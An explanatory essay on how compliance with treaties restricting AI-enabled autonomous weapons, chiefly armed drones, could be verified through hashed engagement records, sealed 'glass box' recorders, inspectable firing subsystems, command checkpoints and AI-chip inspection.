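# Transparency Built into AI-Enabled Weapons as a Basis for International Verification

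## What has to be verified, and why software makes it hard

Built-in transparency means designing a weapon so that outsiders can check a claim about it, for example that it attacks only when a person orders it to. The idea comes from arms control and applies mainly to armed uncrewed vehicles, above all drones, that use artificial intelligence (AI). It addresses a difficulty with any treaty that would ban or restrict autonomous weapons. A drone that fires only on a person's command and one that finds and attacks targets by itself can be the same aircraft, with the same sensors, computer and missiles, and differ only in a software setting.

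Armed forces are already close to that line. According to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), Russia and Ukraine have both added autonomous functions to existing drones, which use AI to navigate, recognise targets and steer themselves towards them. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but McAuliffe thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands will operate there within a few years. In August, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered an AI computing module and object-recognition software from the drone's wreckage.

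### The terms

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With a remotely operated weapon, a person at a distance orders each attack. Around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). Some take off, follow a route and land by themselves, but an operator watching video decides what to strike.

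Discussions of human control often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who orders each attack, and a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine that attacks unless stopped. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it can fire without an order. Some automatic defences are also autonomous, such as the US Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles, though Altmann would exempt close-in systems of this type from a ban.

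In arms control, verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping its treaty obligations. Software engineers use the same word for checking that a program behaves as expected, and *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) points out that this causes confusion. The treaty body is the international organisation that would inspect weapons, hold sealed data and investigate suspected violations. No such organisation yet exists for autonomous weapons.

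Transparency is broader than verification and covers any disclosure that lets others see what a state has or does, whether or not a treaty requires it. Much of it consists of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary exchanges of information or contact that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also separate these measures from arms control proper because they work through openness and cooperation and involve no agreed reductions. The same tool can serve both confidence-building and verification. Altmann suggests that states could start keeping secure records of attacks as a confidence-building measure, before any treaty exists, if a trusted intermediary held the codes that prove the records genuine.

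### How much certainty a treaty needs

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observe in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no verification system. A state would stand to gain more from cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons, because its drones could react within a fraction of a second while an opponent's waited for a signal to travel and an operator to think. A government that suspects its rival of secretly keeping such weapons has a motive to do the same. This is one reason that, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on its verifiability, the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying.

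Under the usual standard, which comes from the US arms control adviser Paul Nitze, verification was adequate if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Complete certainty has never been required. Nitze led the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles opened in 1981. Those talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which he defended in a speech that year. The text of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

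Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American territory. But a hidden missile would not give the Soviet Union a militarily significant capability unless its forces also tested it, trained troops to use it and maintained bases for it, and the United States would notice those activities.

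What counts as "significant" and how much doubt is acceptable are political choices. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. No technical expert had derived either number. Mittelsteadt adds that a mechanism that falls short of Nitze's standard may still be worth having, because a government that is not sure it can cheat undetected may decide not to.

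### From counting missiles to inspecting software

The INF Treaty limited objects that inspectors could count. It entitled them to count the missiles, watch their destruction, return to former missile sites at short notice and monitor the output of the plant that had assembled the Soviet SS-20. The now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe also relied on plain facts. States supplied photographs of each existing type of major weapon and, for battle tanks, the main gun's calibre and the unladen weight.

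Inspectors could also tell look-alike weapons apart, as long as the weapons differed physically. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The two were identical on the outside but had different warhead configurations, which inspectors could distinguish by measuring neutrons.

Inspectors could verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles with the old methods, because bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings are all visible. Altmann considers such a ban the best solution for verification but unattainable, since too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. If remotely operated weapons remain legal and only autonomous ones are forbidden, an inspector can learn almost nothing decisive from the outside of an aircraft.

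Fully autonomous weapons may not differ much on the inside from human-controlled ones either. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a weapon that officially needs a human decision may already be able to find, track, identify, group and prioritise targets, and to control the attack, leaving only the "go" signal to an operator. Conversion to full autonomy, they write, "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A simpler drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need new software. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a drone with machine vision and a specialised AI chip may have a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, depending on the code.

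Mittelsteadt gives three reasons why it is hard to verify a weapon by reading its code. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself in response to data, produces software that even skilled engineers cannot decipher. A running algorithm leaves no visible sign of whether a person or a program is in control. States and companies also guard their algorithms closely. Even if inspectors saw most of the code, an AI program hidden in the rest might control the gun. Mittelsteadt proposes redesigning the weapon so that inspectors need to see only certain parts, called open zones.

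Even a complete and honest inspection could be out of date as soon as the inspectors left, because the owner could then load a different version of the software, as both Mittelsteadt and Altmann stress. This weakens Nitze's argument for accepting imperfect inspection. Hiding SS-20s would also have required hiding crews, bases and test launches, but a government can hide an autonomous mode without hiding any of these, because its lawful fleet of remotely operated drones needs them anyway.

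Gubrud and Altmann see development and testing as the one remaining giveaway. Militarily potent autonomous weapons would probably need a great deal of both under autonomous control, and a large programme of that kind would be difficult to conceal. The argument is persuasive for swarms, whose members have to coordinate with one another. It is weaker for a single drone that already tracks and ranks targets for its operator, because every lawful mission also tests most of what the drone would need to attack alone.

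*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), describes arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". The commission, a government advisory body, opposed a global ban. But it expected that binding limits on military AI would need effective verification, and it asked the US defence and energy departments to lead work on the technology for it.

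The commission's judgement has held up fairly well for inspecting weapons in advance. Altmann, who favours a ban, agrees that nobody can realistically confirm beforehand that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack autonomously. But the commission's phrase covered more than advance inspection, and by 2021 Gubrud and Altmann had already proposed checking attacks after the fact. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is less absolute than the commission. It argues that verification is challenging for any software-based military capability, but that states could achieve it by a variety of methods.

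### What a hash can establish

Several of those methods depend on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The code changes if the file changes, but does not reveal the file's contents. The example below shows the first 16 of the 64 characters that SHA-256, a common hash function, produces for each of two words. The words differ only in their capital letter, a difference of one bit.

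```
Hello  ->  185f8db32271fe25...
hello  ->  2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
```

The code is the same length however long the input is. Mittelsteadt put the Book of Genesis, 39,808 words in the King James Version, through the same function and got a 64-character code. Anyone who runs the same text through the function will get the same code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the text or devise a second text that yields the same code.

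A state could therefore give the treaty body a hash today and keep the file to itself. If the treaty body later had reason to see the file, the state would hand it over and the treaty body would run the function again. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the file since. The file might be the weapon's software or an engagement record, the stored data on one attack: what the operator saw, the commands given, who gave them and when the weapon fired. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, a glass box, a recording device of openly known design, stores each record's hash and the time.

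A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. If a state fabricated a record before hashing it, the fabricated record will still match its hash. If no inspector ever examined the original software, an unchanged hash shows that the program is the same, but inspectors still don't know what it does. Mittelsteadt considers a break in the best hash functions immensely improbable, but earlier functions with official backing turned out to have serious flaws, so a long-lived treaty would need a procedure for replacing its chosen function.

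### Four questions for a built-in mechanism

The rule determines which evidence is useful. A ban would forbid weapons that can attack autonomously. A duty of human command would require a person to order every attack, without restricting the weapon itself. A performance standard would let AI make some decisions if it met stated requirements for safety and reliability. Mittelsteadt divides the proposals similarly, into bans on particular applications, limits on the decisions AI may make, and design standards.

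Under a duty of human command, the treaty body would have to determine whether a person ordered a particular attack. Because this concerns a single past event, a well-protected record might settle it. States would first have to agree on what counts as an order. The US directive on autonomous weapons that Gubrud and Altmann examined in 2013 relies on the operator's "selection" of a target. They found it unclear whether the operator must place a cursor over the target or may simply say "go" when only one group is in view. The treaty body would also get its answer only after the attack, which may not meet Nitze's requirement of detection in time to respond.

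Even perfect records would not be enough to verify a ban, because a weapon could have an autonomous mode that has never been used. In September 2026, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, adopted a description of autonomous weapons, though not a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states in August not to weaken the draft description, which ICRC (2026) calls workable and principled. The adopted text covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. Read literally, this includes a drone with a dormant autonomous mode, even if a person has ordered every shot it has fired.

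Verifying a ban therefore means establishing whether there is any route by which an AI program could issue the command to fire. Examining the drone alone may not settle this. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a networked force one sensor may find the target, a computer elsewhere may analyse the data and a third unit may fire, and that this combination can change with circumstances. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

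Knowing whether the software has changed is useful mainly for judging whether earlier findings still hold. An inspector's conclusion that the AI cannot trigger the weapon, or a test of its reliability, applies only to the version examined. Both a ban and a performance standard would therefore need some way of detecting changes. A duty of human command would need this mostly for the software that makes the records. Armed forces update software for ordinary reasons, so a change does not prove cheating, and the sensible response would be to inspect again.

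The question of how the AI will behave falls under the performance standard, which might require a state to show, for example, how reliably its weapon tells soldiers from civilians. This question is the closest to what software engineers mean by verification, and to the commission's hope for technology that would assure other countries that a weapon "is working as intended". It is probably also the hardest of the four to answer. Fujimoto and Benz note that trained experts could check neutron measurements on Soviet missiles against an objective standard, but they find no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. In their judgement, research that tries to break neural networks down into components people can understand has not produced conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

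## Sealed records that show whether a person ordered an attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check compliance with a duty of human command. They made the proposal in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour limits on such weapons. Their scheme collects evidence about each attack and leaves the weapon's software alone. The state keeps the evidence, and the treaty body holds only a hash of it.

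At a CCW experts' meeting in 2014, sceptics often said that verification would require software inspections that states would never permit. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, replied by pointing to the scheme in the working paper. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 and added details, including a variant for weapons that blow themselves up.

### What the console and the weapon record

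The scheme puts recorders at the operator's console and on the weapon. The console's recorder stores the video and other data the operator saw, and the commands the console received. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console.

The record also contains codes that identify the operator, who controls the weapon, and the commander, under whose authority the attack takes place. One person may fill both roles. Gubrud and Altmann suggest storing the codes in encrypted form on physical keys. The weapon would not work without the keys, and their holders would be personally accountable for controlling them at all times.

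Only a short stretch of this data becomes the engagement record. In Altmann's version, the record begins just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to fire. The recorder on the weapon logs when the weapon launches a missile or fires a gun.

The glass boxes are separate from these recorders, which hold secret tactical data and stay under national control. The glass box on the weapon could detect a shot by itself or rely on a signal from the weapon. Independent detection would be safer, because a state could suppress the signal by altering the weapon's software.

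### The use-of-force identifier

When an engagement record is complete, the glass box at the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a use-of-force identifier. The console's glass box immediately sends the identifier over the ordinary communications link to the glass box on the weapon, which stores it with the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data.

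Investigators can compare the times recorded in the two boxes to check that the order came before the shot, since a later order cannot have caused it. The identifier on the weapon also shows that this weapon was in contact with this console. Gubrud and Altmann take this to show contact at the time of the attack, but strictly it shows contact just afterwards, because the console sends the identifier only once the attack is over.

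Inspectors from the treaty body would visit periodically to copy the identifiers and check that the glass boxes worked and that the state had installed them properly. Altmann suggests that, for more frequent access, a state could gather its identifiers on a national server, and the treaty body would download them over a secure channel.

The treaty body would ask for the original data later, when it no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year. If the hash still matched, the treaty body would examine what the operator saw and did. A state has its own reason to cooperate, because a genuine record can refute a false accusation.

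Gubrud and Altmann propose letting the state reveal only selected details to the inquiry. But a single hash can authenticate only a complete file. To release the operator's commands while withholding the video, for example, the state would need to have hashed the two separately at the time of the attack. The published descriptions leave unclear whether records would be hashed this way.

Gubrud and Altmann also underestimate the risk of leaks. They write that a stolen database of identifiers would contain only "strings of gibberish", and Altmann agrees that it would yield no useful intelligence. That is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show how often and at what hours a force fires its drones. If an enemy obtained these times quickly, they might reveal preparations for an offensive. Collecting identifiers during occasional visits would be less risky than downloading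 them frequently.

### One attack, step by step

The times below are invented. An operator at a console attacks a vehicle with a missile from a reusable drone.

| Time | At the console | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The operator selects the vehicle | |
| 14:02:31 | The operator orders the shot | |
| 14:02:33 | | The missile leaves; the glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's data |
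| 14:02:36 | The record ends; the glass box stores its hash with the time 14:02:31 | |
| 14:02:37 | The glass box sends the identifier | The glass box stores the identifier |

Nine months later, the treaty body asks for the record. If there was no violation, the hash matches, the attack order precedes the shot by two seconds, and both boxes contain the same identifier. The traces left by a violation would depend on its type, and some violations would leave none.

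| What really happened | What investigators would find |
|---|---|
| The drone fired without an order | A shot at 14:02:33, with no identifier in either box |
| The crew entered an order afterwards to cover for the drone | An order timed at, say, 14:04:50, after the shot |
| The operator gave the order to a different drone | An identifier in the other drone's box, but none in this one |
| Someone edited the record months later | A hash that does not match |
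| The state destroyed the record | An identifier with no file behind it |
| The drone and its console had no glass boxes | Nothing, unless someone outside the system noticed the strike |
| Software gave the order, and the state recorded it as the operator's | No mismatch |
| The operator approved the attack without considering it | No mismatch |

Comparing the times works only if the two clocks agree. In this example, a clock error of three seconds could make a lawful shot appear to come before its order, or conceal that someone added the order just after the shot. Gubrud and Altmann do not specify how to keep the clocks aligned. Satellite navigation signals are a common source of precise time, but an enemy can interfere with them. Sauer writes in *Stepping back from the brink* that Iran seems to have hijacked a US drone in 2011 by feeding it false GPS data.

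An order given before an attack is necessary but not sufficient to show that a person ordered that attack. A drone might receive a genuine order to attack one vehicle and then fire at another. The times would look correct, so investigators would have to compare the operator's video with the drone's data and evidence from the site.

### Weapons destroyed in the attack

Many drones explode on their target, which would destroy any glass box on board. In Altmann's variant, such a drone sends its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station stores the data and computes the hashes for both the console and the drone. Altmann says that states still need to devise the rules for such weapons.

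This variant is much weaker than the scheme for reusable drones. With a reusable drone, a forger has to make the records of two devices in different places match. Here both hashes come from the same station, so the forger has to control only one device. No record of the moment of attack survives on the drone, so the best remaining evidence that the operator was in control is the drone's last transmission.

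The weakness matters because expendable drones are now so common. Kallenborn reports that by early 2025 both Russia and Ukraine had built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann calls the cost of secure records negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This is plausible for large aircraft that return to base, but for cheap drones the heavier burden would be registering and inspecting each one. Keeping the glass boxes at the consoles would reduce that burden, since one console can control many drones in succession, but it would leave the treaty body with the weaker form of evidence.

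### How many strikes to check

Altmann would have the treaty body check attacks chosen at random and attacks that another state has raised doubts about. Suppose witnesses, satellite images and wreckage have established that a state carried out 10,000 drone strikes in a year. The state has no valid record for 50 of them. The treaty body, which does not know this, picks 100 of the strikes at random and asks for their records.

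The chance that the first strike picked has a valid record is 9,950 in 10,000. If it does, the chance for the next is 9,949 in 9,999, and so on. Multiplying the 100 fractions gives the chance that the treaty body finds nothing wrong:

```
9,950/10,000 × 9,949/9,999 × ... × 9,851/9,901 = 0.604
```

The audit therefore has a 39.6% probability of finding at least one missing or invalid record. With 500 checks, the probability rises to 92.4%. If the state kept cheating at the same rate for a second year and the treaty body again made 100 checks, the probability of at least one discovery would rise to 63.5% over the two years.

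Random checks are much worse at finding rare violations. If only five of the 10,000 strikes lacked valid records, 500 checks would have a 22.6% chance of finding at least one. An isolated autonomous attack would probably be discovered only if someone had grounds to challenge it.

To find missing records, the treaty body must draw its sample from strikes that others have observed. If a state carried out 10,000 strikes and made no record of 50 of them, its log would contain 9,950 valid entries, and inspectors could open every one and find nothing wrong. Altmann does not say which list the random selection should come from. Sampling the log is still useful for checking whether the existing records contain proper orders.

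Better logging would solve part of the problem, though no log can reveal that an entry is missing if nobody ever made it. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a log that fails its check if an intruder removes or alters an entry or cuts the log short, because an auditor holds a safe copy of the key used to seal it. Gubrud and Altmann do not specify this protection. In their scheme, each identifier stands alone, so deleting one between inspections would not disturb the others.

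A list of observed strikes has gaps, and the calculation does not cover strikes missing from the list. People film attacks on cities more often than attacks at sea or in empty country, and a state that wanted to use autonomous weapons secretly would choose places where few people were watching. The treaty body would also have to show that each strike came from this state's drones, since the state might blame an explosion on artillery or on its enemy.

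The state would have to say which identifier belonged to which strike, because an identifier contains a time but no location. The treaty body could then compare the video with the site and check that the state had not offered the same record for two strikes. A missing record would be grounds for an inquiry, but it would not by itself prove an autonomous attack, because recorders can fail.

### False data and unregistered weapons

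A hash does not expose data that was already false when it was hashed. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim for evidence that is hard to forge without claiming to rule out forgery. A convincing forgery would need video of the screen, video of the operator's hands, a log of commands and data from the drone, all consistent with one another.

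Forgery is also harder because the state has to commit to its version of events within seconds of the attack, before it can know what a bystander's phone or a satellite has recorded. This is probably the scheme's best protection against false data, and it depends on the glass box promptly timestamping each hash from its own clock. The protection is weaker now than it was in 2013 because software can generate realistic video, which a state could prepare in advance.

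Designers of a similar system for nuclear warheads face the same difficulty. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, acknowledge that any verification system relies on accurate underlying data. They expect the American and Russian warhead databases to be accurate because both governments need them to be. A false entry could lead to a lost or stolen warhead, and foreign intelligence services might notice the inconsistency.

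That argument carries over only partly to drone strikes. Altmann points out that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and they presumably want accurate records for their own use. But a false entry about who gave an order would not cause anyone to lose a weapon. Commanders could know the truth and keep the false version for inspectors.

An identity key in its slot shows that the key was there, but not who, if anyone, was sitting at the console. Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) make the same point in *A-Tag* about digital signatures, which software can produce with nobody present. They built a prototype for phones that signs a file only after motion sensors detect the tiny movements of a living person's hand. The detection method they chose wrongly accepted about 0.015% of 61,000 attempts on Android and none of 40,000 on Apple's iOS.

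A similar sensor in the firing control would make it harder for a program to give the order while the operator's key was in its slot. The sensor would not identify the operator, and Gharib and colleagues make no claim about what the signed file means. Their security analysis also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the software that checks for a living person. Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating would own the console, so inspectors would first need a reason to trust the device.

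Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but if a state kept a drone off the register and flew it from an unregistered console, the records would show no gap. To find such weapons, Altmann would go outside the record system and use base inspections, observation of manoeuvres, witness reports and internet searches. The kind of battlefield evidence that Kallenborn proposes to collect could also reveal a strike or a weapon missing from the records.

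If every lawful reusable drone had to carry a glass box, a captured drone without one would itself be evidence of a violation, and nobody would need to work out what its software did. This would not work for expendable drones if their only glass boxes were at the consoles.

States might now enter a treaty with autonomous weapons already in stock. In 2024, Altmann wrote that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models used in Libya and Ukraine, so armed forces would not have to give up anything they strongly depended on. Since then, GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, has reported that autonomous weapons have been deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. The 2013 proposal would oblige states to declare existing weapons they were going to destroy, but the glass boxes cannot show whether such a declaration is complete.

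### Jammed links

Jamming can make a lawful attack look suspicious. If jamming begins after the drone receives the order but before it receives the identifier, the drone will fire as instructed and its glass box will contain no identifier. Gubrud and Altmann do not say how the treaty body should treat such a case.

In this design, jamming a radio link does not stop the console from recording, so the treaty body could reasonably excuse a missing identifier on the drone but still require a complete record at the console, with an order timed before the shot. This rule works less well for drones that explode on their target, because their last data has to travel over the jammed link.

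Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to do without the link altogether, which Sauer calls a key incentive for more autonomy. As a compromise, an operator can choose the target while the link still works, and the drone can then steer itself through the final approach. The engagement record would show the operator's choice, but perhaps not whether the drone struck the same object. Whether the attack was lawful would depend on what states had agreed to count as an order.

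If the drone chose a new target after losing contact, there would be no order to record, and the scheme would correctly indicate a violation. But where jamming is heavy, an army that obeyed the rule and required an order for every attack would have to forgo some attacks that a rival with autonomous drones could still make, and the record system would not make up for that disadvantage.

### Proving an order and proving judgement

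A person can order an attack without judging whether it is justified. Operators tend to trust automated systems uncritically. Sauer lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the risks of autonomy in weapons. An operator who approves whatever the computer suggests leaves the same hash, time and key codes as one who studies each target.

Under the standards Gubrud and Altmann propose, pressing a button is not enough, because the commander must also have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the military objective against the risk to civilians. This information must be sufficient without any machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data. A commander who lacks it must hold fire, and an operator must refuse to use a system that does not give positive control over the choice of target and the attack.

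They also propose rules for the controls. If it is at all unclear which target is meant, the operator might have to select it with one unmistakable action and begin the attack with another. The system might also ask for confirmation. The treaty might forbid control through a brain-computer interface, because a conscious decision alone could then count as selecting a target.

Such rules make accidental or unthinking approval less likely, and the records would show whether operators had followed them. Gubrud and Altmann go further and say that scientists in their group are developing safeguards that could verify a decision "based on human, not machine judgment". The mechanism they describe does not verify this, because it stores what was on the screen and what the operator did, and investigators can only infer from those records what the operator was thinking.

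The inference could still be strong in some cases. If the video is too blurred to tell a soldier from a farmer, the operator cannot have met the standard, whatever they were thinking. A series of records might reveal more than any single one. An operator who approved 200 targets in a row, each within two seconds of its appearance, was almost certainly not assessing them. To find such a pattern, the treaty body would have to open many records from the same console, and states would probably resist this more than they would resist occasional requests.

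Even then, the engagement record would omit some relevant history, because it begins just before the operator selects the target. If an AI program had put the target on a list that morning, the record might show only an operator attacking a given location. To check that the commander had not relied on machine assessment, investigators would also need the planning data, which the scheme does not seal.

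A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring only that a person order the attack, which these records can show fairly well, but it would then permit the nearly automatic approvals that worry advocates of human control. A treaty that required judgement would need evidence beyond the records, such as how armed forces train their operators and how many targets they expect each one to handle. Sauer suggests minimum standards for the design of controls and agreed procedures for keeping people responsible while a system operates. Inspectors could examine those standards before any attack is under investigation.

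### What exists so far

There appears to be no published prototype, simulation or detailed technical critique of the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 description a conceptual sketch. Eleven years later, Altmann still listed developing and testing the glass boxes as future work, along with a systematic study of how states might cheat. Simulations could come first, but governments would have to cooperate on later hardware tests, as the United Kingdom and Norway did in their joint work on nuclear verification. Fujimoto and Benz judge more broadly that technical verification is not yet ready for the problems military AI will bring.

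The warhead system has progressed further. In Perry and Zhukov's design, the owner adds a sealed entry each time a warhead moves or is inspected. Each entry is linked to the previous one, so nobody can rewrite the warhead's history unnoticed. A mathematical proof shows that each change obeys the treaty's rules without revealing the change itself. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, demonstrated a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023, and the system's code is public.

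Glass boxes could use linked entries like those in the warhead system, which would expose deletions between inspections. They could also copy its pairing of an American hash function with a Russian one. The combination remains secure as long as either function is unbroken, so neither government has to rely on the other's standard.

In 2017, Altmann and Sauer suggested in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that a blockchain might improve the glass-box approach, though they conceded that verification would not be easy. A blockchain is a database that many parties hold in identical copies, with each block of entries linked to the one before. It would make it hard for a state, or the treaty body itself, to remove an identifier later. It would not correct a record that was false when entered, and every party with a copy could read the times of the attacks unless the system encrypted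 them or delayed their release.

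## Opening only part of the weapon to inspectors

Engagement records cannot reveal an autonomous mode that nobody has used yet. To find one, inspectors have to examine the weapon itself, but its owner will not show them everything. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, they would look only at the parts that fire the weapon and work out where those parts can get their instructions. They would not need to understand the AI or even locate it.

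### Open and closed zones

A military drone has subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing. Each usually runs its own software, some of which may be AI, and an operating system coordinates them. Mittelsteadt thinks states are unlikely to let anyone inspect the operating system, so he accepts it as a black box.

States would first agree which functions a person must control, then open the subsystems that carry them out to inspectors. If the rule is a duty of human command, the main subsystem to open is the one that releases the weapon. Subsystems irrelevant to the rule, such as fuel management, would stay in closed zones. Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI, so the owner would not have to prove anything about those zones and would gain nothing by hiding an AI in one.

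The inspectors would examine the code or hardware of the open zone to check that it contains no AI, and trace each of its inputs back to the source. If an instruction to fire can come from a closed zone, they have to conclude that an AI could possibly fire the weapon. If such instructions can come only from a person, through parts the inspectors have examined, the weapon passes.

The simplest way to keep a closed zone from sending commands is an air gap, meaning no physical connection. If no wire or radio link joins the AI to the missile release, the AI cannot launch the missile. But a firing system usually needs some information from the rest of the aircraft, even if only the target's position, so a complete air gap would make many weapons useless.

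The alternative is a command checkpoint, an interface that every instruction to the open zone must pass through. It checks who sent each instruction and blocks any that the sender isn't authorized to give. Mittelsteadt expects the checkpoint's code to be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand. A checkpoint can also give different senders different rights. For example, it might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI in a closed zone but refuse that AI's order to fire. Mittelsteadt calls this mixed version a "centaur checkpoint".

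If a checkpoint is only software and runs on the same computer as the closed zones, the closed operating system controls its memory and might alter or bypass it. He does not address this weakness, but his own comparison illustrates it. He suggests that Apple would sooner let inspectors read the code of the iPhone's flashlight app than that of the whole phone. But Siri, the phone's AI assistant, can also turn on the light, and an inspector who read only the flashlight app might never find out. A checkpoint would therefore need its own processor, or a small open program underneath the operating system to keep the zones apart.

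### One drone, three designs

Suppose a drone carries a missile, and its closed zones include an AI that recognises vehicles. The diagram shows three ways to connect the parts. Mittelsteadt describes the first two, and the third applies his mixed checkpoint.

```
A  operator's console [open] → order to fire → checkpoint [open] → missile release [open]

B  operator's console [open] → order to fire → mission computer [closed] → missile release [open]

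C  recognition AI [closed] → suggested target → operator's console [open]
   recognition AI [closed] → coordinates → checkpoint [open]
   operator's console [open] → order to fire → checkpoint [open] → missile release [open]
```

Design A passes. The proposal does not specify how the checkpoint would recognise the operator's order, but the console could add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The drone's radio could then stay closed to inspectors, because it could carry an order but not forge one. The radio might still store a genuine order and resend it later, so each order would need a serial number that the checkpoint accepted only once.

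Inspectors must be able to examine the console as well as the drone. If they examine only the drone, they can trace an order to the ground station but cannot tell whether a person or an AI there issued it.

Design B fails because the operator's order passes through a closed computer on its way to the missile, and an AI in that computer could send the same command by itself. Inspectors therefore cannot confirm compliance, but the owner has not necessarily cheated, since the operator may have ordered every shot. The owner could correct the fault by rerouting the order.

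In design C, the AI picks out a vehicle, the operator approves it, and the missile uses the AI's coordinates. Inspectors would find that only the operator can give the order to fire, so the drone satisfies a rule that a person must order each attack. But the AI chooses which targets the operator sees. If it mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and the console shows only a symbol on a map, the operator will approve an attack on a tractor without breaking the rule.

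Inspectors cannot tell from this inspection, or from an engagement record, whether the operator judged the target independently. Gubrud and Altmann's standard, which forbids relying on machine assessment, would rule out a design C drone that showed only the symbol. Inspectors could partly address this problem by requiring an open path for unprocessed video from the camera to the console, so that the operator could at least check the AI's suggestion.

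An AI that supplies coordinates might also send new ones after the operator has approved the target. For a building, the checkpoint could prevent this by making the coordinates part of the signed order and rejecting any change. But a moving vehicle's coordinates need constant updates, and a checkpoint simple enough to inspect could not distinguish updates that follow the approved vehicle from ones that switch to the vehicle behind it. The checkpoint could limit how far the aim point may move each second, but that would give little protection on a crowded road.

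### Drones that are themselves the missile

The method suits an aircraft with a separate missile better than a drone that flies into its target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a small module that Ukrainian units attach to such drones. Once the pilot marks an object on the screen and approves the attack, the software steers the drone into it from up to two kilometres away. By the end of 2025, the manufacturer had supplied more than 50,000 modules.

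The drone attacks by steering itself into the target, so to confirm that it can hit only what the pilot marked, inspectors would have to open the software that tracks the target and controls the flight. Developers are especially keen to protect this software. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks, and Ukraine encrypts its onboard AI software to keep its lead.

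A treaty could instead open only the fuse to inspectors and require a signed order before the warhead can arm. Inspectors could then verify that a person had authorised an explosion, but the closed software would still determine where it happened. Some existing drones would not meet even this limited requirement. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone that can detonate its charge on a command from its machine-vision system.

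Sometimes the hardware alone rules out a human order during the flight. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was one of a group of drones with cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Someone had programmed it to fly to a petrol station. Investigators believe it was then meant to choose its final target, such as a propane tank, by itself. An inspector could tell from the missing antennas, without reading any code, that nobody could have approved that choice on the way.

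### Looking for AI chips

If states refused to show any code, inspectors could look for AI chips instead. Developers train an AI model in advance, usually on other computers, so inspectors would look for the hardware that runs the finished model. Recognising objects in video takes a huge number of multiplications, many of which a computer can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and AI application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed only for AI, can do many more at once than a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. AI chips also save time by using less precise numbers and keeping memory close to the processor.

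Mittelsteadt considers a firing subsystem unlikely to be under AI control if it has no AI chip and no connection to a subsystem that might contain AI. Inspecting chips reveals less than reading code does, because much of a chip's design is invisible to the naked eye. But he calls the method blunt and recommends it as a first pass to decide which weapons need closer scrutiny.

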